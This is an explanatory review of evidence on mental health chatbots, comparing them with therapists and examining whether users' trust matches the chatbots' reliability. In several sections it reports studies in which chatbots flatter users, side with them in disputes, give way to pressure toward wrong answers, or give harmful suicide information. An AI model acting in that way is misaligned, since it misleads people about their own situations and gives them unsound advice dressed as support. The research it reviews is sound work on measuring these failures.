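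Chatbots are hardest to compare with no help at all, because people who turn to nobody leave few records. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 adults for the charity Mental Health UK, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Two thirds of these users found it beneficial, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. These are self-reports, and nobody knows how the same people would have fared without a chatbot. Between 3% and 15% of therapy patients also report unwanted effects, but these include effects of all kinds, most of them presumably less serious than thoughts of suicide.

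### Children and teenagers

Most of this evidence concerns adults. Herbener's participants were university students, and Limbic's trial included only adults. Rein and colleagues wrote some of their conversations as if the user were under 18, and the models scored almost the same on these (70.7%) as on the adult ones (71.0%). But the criteria for under-18s did not require the different help a minor needs, such as involving a parent or finding another adult when the parent is the danger, so a model could score well on a minor's conversation with a reply suited to an adult.

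Researchers have only recently built tests of how safe chatbots are for young people. In July 2026 apgard, a company that works on AI safety for young people, released one that uses AI-generated conversations about eating disorders, self-harm and other risks. It planned to release a version at the end of the year that tracks signs of risk over time. Most of the research on chatbots and suicide reviewed in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* uses a single scripted message, whereas a teenager may chat with a chatbot for months.

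Professionals also do worse with children than with adults, at least in ordinary services. Warren and colleagues (2010) found that among American children and adolescents in routine care, 24% of those in a public mental health system and 14% of those in private managed care had got worse by the end of treatment. Families in the public system tend to have more severe problems and less money, so the gap is weak evidence about the quality of its therapists.

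In these tests, as in the trials of chatbots, the person in distress does the typing, so the tests don't measure how well a chatbot handles a parent's second-hand account of a child. To measure that, researchers would have to simulate parents who leave out or misread the most important fact, and check whether the chatbot asks about it.

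## Does trust follow reliability?

Chatbots and professionals both miss problems, so neither deserves complete trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches a source's reliability. This requires relying on the source about as much as its record warrants and telling its good advice from its bad. Someone who manages only the first might follow a sensible share of a chatbot's advice but often the wrong pieces of it.

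Too little trust is also a mistake, because sound advice doesn't help someone who ignores it. MIT AgeLab's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* argues that the success of medical chatbots depends on users' trust as well as on what the system can do.

### An adviser that is right 80 times in 100

In this invented example, a chatbot gives sound answers to 80 of 100 questions and unsound answers to the rest, and the person asking can't tell which are which.

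| What the person does | Unsound answers accepted | Sound answers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 answers at random | 16 | 16 |

The person in the last row matches her trust exactly to the chatbot's record, but she makes more mistakes than someone who accepts every answer. She accepts 80 answers, 16 of them unsound, and refuses 20, 16 of them sound. That is 32 mistakes, compared with 20 for someone who accepts everything.

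The best policy depends on how much harm each mistake does. If 20 of 100 answers are bad, and following a bad answer does four times as much harm as missing a good one, accepting everything does 20 × 4 = 80 units of harm and refusing everything also does 80. If the ratio is above four, refusing everything is better. On average, accepting answers at random does an amount of harm between the two, so it never does less harm than the better policy.

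It can therefore be reasonable to refuse advice from a source that is usually right, especially when a good alternative exists. If the mother of the sleepless 13-year-old can see a psychologist tomorrow, refusing sound advice from a chatbot delays help by one day. If the appointment is seven weeks away, refusing may mean seven more weeks of poor sleep for her son, and a bad answer is then less likely to be four times as harmful as refusing a good one. The harm also depends on the question, since a bad tip about phones does far less damage than false reassurance that a boy is safe. Low comfort with AI in a survey of parents is therefore weak evidence that they misjudge its reliability, because many of them may have a doctor to call.

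Someone who can tell which answers are unsound escapes this trade-off, so it matters a great deal how well people can do that.

### Can people recognise bad advice?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, using 150 questions that people had asked doctors on an American health website. They had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 adults rated a mixture of these and the doctors' answers without knowing who had written them.

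| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers judged the AI's sound answers only slightly more favourably than its unsound ones. If they judged the invented chatbot's answers this well, they would accept about 17 of its 20 unsound answers and refuse 4 of the 80 sound ones. Their judgement would hardly help them, because refusing every answer would become the better policy once a bad answer did 4.4 times as much harm as missing a good one, compared with 4 times if they simply accepted everything.

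In another of the experiments, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, as they would be by chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The study probably overstates how badly readers did. "Low accuracy" included answers that most of the physicians marked "maybe" and none marked wrong. At least three of the four physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers they were sorting, and they scored those answers well below the doctors' answers. Six other physicians, who did not know the sources, found no clear difference between the two. Some of the answers labeled low accuracy may have been fine, in which case readers were right to accept them. Participants were also imagining someone else's illness, and newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.

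Emotional advice seldom has a correct answer that an expert can look up, so researchers check for particular faults instead. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's account of what caused a problem or who is to blame. GPT-5.6 replied three times to each of about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The friend and the therapist both offered more comfort than the default. But the friend endorsed more and suggested fewer other ways of seeing the situation, while the therapist did the opposite.

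Lay raters mostly missed this difference. By majority vote, they identified endorsement in 60% of the cases where both clinically trained raters had found it, and wrongly reported it in 14% of the replies without it. They also rated the friend and the therapist as about equally helpful and desirable.

In the invented example, people who spotted unsound answers this well would accept 8 of the 20 and refuse about 11 of the 80 sound ones. They would do better than someone who refused everything, unless accepting a bad answer were nearly nine times as harmful as missing a good one. That is an improvement on the medical readers, but it overstates how well ordinary users would do. The lay raters were looking for a named fault in a stranger's conversation, and their judgments were combined by vote. A user has to notice on her own that a chatbot is agreeing too readily with her opinion. Agreement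 isn't always a fault either, since some people who complain about an unfair boss are right.

Experts and lay readers may also look for different things in the same reply. In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025), a clinical psychologist who co-wrote the paper reviewed 100 AI replies and gave them an average of 5.00 for factual accuracy but only 1.82 for emotional attunement, the quality for which lay readers tend to rate AI above people. This was one person's judgement, and the 23 therapists in the study by Wang and colleagues liked the AI's answers about as much as the public did, so experts may not always see faults that users miss.

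Users' satisfaction is an even weaker guide to reliability. Nearly all the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for emotional advice called it helpful, but no expert checked the advice. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues that satisfaction surveys and empathy ratings barely measure the qualities that make a mental health chatbot safe.

### Agreement earns trust

Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot can easily tell whether it agrees with them, but can't easily check whether its verdict is right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used two experiments to test how this affects trust. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third.

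In the two experiments with written scenarios, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users judge who was at fault. They took the part of the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In one of these experiments, the researchers also told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, though an AI had written all the replies.

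In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 7 on performance (whether the adviser is capable and dependable) and on morality (whether it is truthful and has integrity). The table shows how many points the agreeing replies added to or took from each score.

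| Experiment | "I was in the right" | Willingness to make amends | Performance trust | Moral trust | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Scenario, stated author varied (801) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.68 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Live chat (800) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.43 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

In the scenarios, the replies that people trusted more contained worse advice, at least by the forum's standard. The live chat is a better test of the mechanism. The model's verdict didn't depend on what the user had done, so it wasn't evidence of who was right, yet participants still trusted the model's competence more when it agreed with them. They called the flattering model "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

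The design exaggerates the problem in one respect. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral adviser for comparison, and an adviser that condemns people whatever they say also deserves distrust. They explain that they didn't include a neutral adviser because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The gains in trust were modest, at 6% to 9% in the first scenario experiment and the live chat.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini, which had no instructions about style, with three versions given written instructions. One, the "objective" version, put accuracy before agreement, and the other two were sycophantic to different degrees. When the researchers asked factual questions and then pressed for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%. About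 400 people then used the models to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less trustworthy than the ordinary one, and as less respectful and satisfying than all the others.

The participants had not seen how accurately the models answered the factual questions, which were a separate test, and nobody can look up the right answer on the four-day week. The experiment suggests that people dislike the manner of an adviser that stands its ground, and that advisers with this manner give better answers under pressure. Participants trusted the extra-sycophantic model no more than the ordinary one, so flattery may stop increasing trust after a certain point.

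*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a similar result and gives the best reason for optimism. Its 1,500 participants made decisions about things such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Each said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the user's leaning than one against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they had not, and their answers to questions with a correct solution improved a little. More than 80% of 249 researchers had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and enjoyed it less.

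Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. That works when the AI also supplies facts the user lacks, as it can about investments. In a family quarrel, the chatbot knows only what the user has told it. If the mother writes that her son is just gaming too much and the chatbot agrees, she learns nothing from its reply once she discounts the flattery.

An AI's agreement with its users may also change where they go for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an AI for three weeks or had no AI. Those with a sycophantic AI still preferred advice from friends and family, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than that of people with a neutral AI. Feeling understood by the AI, but not feeling more certain, statistically accounted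 for more than half of this difference.

### Other things that earn trust

Earlier experiments and interviews found that the stated author of advice, a warm tone and familiarity all raise or lower trust. These factors differ in how much they indicate about reliability, and tone indicates almost nothing. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adolescents trusted the chatbot that said "I care" more than one that gave much the same guidance without claiming feelings.

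Familiarity is evidence of reliability only if people find out when the advice was bad. People soon notice when a bedtime routine doesn't work, but someone who accepts mistaken reassurance about a withdrawn child may never learn that it was wrong. A year of pleasant conversations could therefore raise trust without providing any evidence that the advice is reliable. *TherapyProbe* (2026) warns that people who bond with a chatbot may overestimate the care it can give. It cites a study in which 18 of 24 users of two older mental health chatbots reported such a bond.

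People also trust AI more when they expect it to perform well, which is sensible if they have evidence for that expectation. Few of the parents in the Harvard survey who expected AI to match professionals could have had much evidence for it. Those parents also wanted a professional's recommendation, which is a better guide if the professional has examined the chatbot.

People do distinguish between tasks when they think about AI in general. *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* (Benda, Desai et al., 2024) surveyed 500 US adults in September 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. It found that 71.4% were comfortable with an AI recommending general wellness strategies in place of a professional, but only 24.6% were comfortable with it telling someone they had depression. This distinction seems sensible, because a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than general wellness advice.

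The distinction may disappear when people are reading a text. In the survey experiment by Sun and colleagues, readers trusted health information about equally whether it was general or concerned symptoms or treatment. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that people who would be wary of AI for serious matters may lose that wariness once they read a fluent answer.

### Do people judge therapists any better?

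Distrust of therapists often has little to do with how good they are. Some users of the chatbot Ash avoided therapists out of shame or fear of gossip. In Benda's survey, 47.6% would share mental health information with a chatbot and 77.8% were comfortable sharing it with a professional, but more than a fifth were not. These feelings are good reasons to choose a listener who is easier to talk to, but they are poor evidence about whose advice is sound.

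Other people have better grounds for distrust. Someone whose therapist told her parents what she had said in confidence has learned something important about that therapist, but less about the next one, because therapists differ so much. A chatbot gives the same kind of answers to everyone until its maker changes it, so one bad answer is a better guide to what to expect next time.

Trust in therapists can be too high as well. *Mind Companion* (2026) showed experts excerpts from therapy with two replies, one from the human therapist and one from GPT-5.2. The experts rated the AI's replies at 5.30 for overall quality and the therapist's at 3.52. They also judged that 90% of the AI's replies fitted the principles of acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings and act on their values, compared with 38% of the therapist's. A spoken remark can look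 clumsy in a transcript, and the researchers were testing their own system, so this does not show that the therapist did a bad job. But it is a reason not to assume that a human reply is the safe choice.

*TherapyGym* (2026) used 133 real sessions led by clinicians. The suppliers of the data had labelled 110 of them high quality and 23 low quality. An AI judge that had not seen the labels scored the high-quality sessions about three times as high for therapeutic skill as the low-quality ones. It also found improper medical or medication advice at a rate of 39% in the low-quality sessions and 7% in the high-quality ones. The sessions are not a random sample, so they can't show how common poor therapy is. The labels also didn't come from the clients, so we don't know whether those in the 23 low-quality sessions noticed anything wrong.

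Clients may have some sense of how good their therapy is, since their ratings of the bond with a therapist are weakly related to how well they are doing at the end of treatment. Most people's overall trust in therapists is probably also more sensible than their trust in chatbots, because therapists are licensed and supervised, and therapy has been tested in decades of trials. But there is little reason to think that people are better at recognising a particular piece of bad advice when it comes from a therapist.

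### Setting the right overall level

Independent testing gives people a reason to trust one chatbot more than another, and researchers have tried it more than any other measure. Its main weakness is that experts disagree about how to rate chatbots' responses. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which introduces an open test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations. Two clinicians gave the same rating 48% of the time on how well the chatbot detected risk and 36% of the time on whether it acted properly. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test in which a simulator plays the adolescent, three clinicians rated each of 30 conversations, and their agreement was 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange.

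With this much disagreement, a test can't reliably rank two chatbots with similar scores, but it can still expose a large failure. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a later study of the same suicide test, an AI judge rated half of 90 conversations as potentially very harmful because the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or in danger. Clinicians might disagree about some of those cases, but they would agree that a rate like that is unacceptable.

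Many tests also don't involve people. According to *TherapyProbe*, 77% of studies of mental health chatbots built on language models used only scripted cases. Such tests help developers find faults, but they don't show whether children who use the chatbot get better, which is what a parent wants to know.

A certificate would put test results in a form a parent could recognise, but there is little evidence on certificates so far. Sun and colleagues describe a study in which certification labels for AI in general eased people's concerns about privacy and data protection, but not concerns such as how well the AI performs. If a parent took a privacy certificate as proof of good advice, her trust would become less accurate.

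A certificate would also have to cover a particular product, because the same model can behave very differently in two apps. When Naveed and Fain changed only the written instructions, accuracy under pressure fell from 81.9% to 8.7%. A model's certificate would be weak evidence of how an app built on it behaves, and an update could make even the app's own certificate out of date.

Researchers have thoroughly tested disclosure in experiments that attribute the same words to different authors. Telling people that advice came from an AI lowers the trust they report but does not help them pick out bad advice. Cheng and colleagues found that people who believed a reply came from an AI rated it 0.56 points lower for performance and 1.09 lower for morality. Yet flattering replies convinced them that they were in the right as much as they convinced people who thought a person had written the replies.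 Telling users how often a chatbot is wrong on questions like theirs would be more useful than a notice saying "this is an AI". Benda and colleagues recommend research on how to convey an AI's accuracy.

Many parents ask for a clinician's referral, which would give them someone to return to if the advice went wrong. In Benda's survey, 81.6% said that the health professional would be responsible if an AI misdiagnosed someone. But neither this survey nor the one of parents tested whether a referral leads people to trust good chatbots more than bad ones. That depends on what the clinician knows. In Shekar's study, physicians who knew they were judging AI answers rated them lower, so a clinician's advice might lead parents to trust chatbots too little. A clinician who had tried one chatbot for an afternoon would have little to add to a parent's own impression.

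### Learning to check, or fixing the chatbot

These measures all act on the overall level of trust, and only teaching people to check advice could also help them tell a good answer from a bad one. Cheng and colleagues propose lessons about sycophancy, modelled on programmes that prepare people for misinformation, but they did not test any. Chi's results are discouraging, because lay raters missed 40% of the endorsement even though the researchers had asked them to look for it. Experience with AI may help. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning after consulting it than others did.

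Users can check whether a chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story, even if they have no skill at spotting faults. Naveed and Fain tested this by giving a model the same conflict twice, told from opposite sides, to see whether it declared each storyteller blameless. A user can do the same by describing the quarrel in a new conversation as the other person would tell it. The mother could write as her son, who thinks she blames everything on games. If the chatbot sides with both of them, she learns nothing from its agreement. If it asks both of them what happens at school, she learns more than she could from any certificate. It is unclear whether people would bother to do this when they are upset.

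Developers could also improve the advice, so that users have less bad advice to detect. They may have a commercial reason not to, since the objective model in Naveed and Fain's study was less popular. But Chi and colleagues found that comforting someone and endorsing their view are almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04), so a chatbot can do one without the other. Their therapist version comforted people more than the default model did and agreed with them less, and lay raters found it about as helpful as the friend who took their side. Those raters had no stake in the argument, and people who do may be harder to please.
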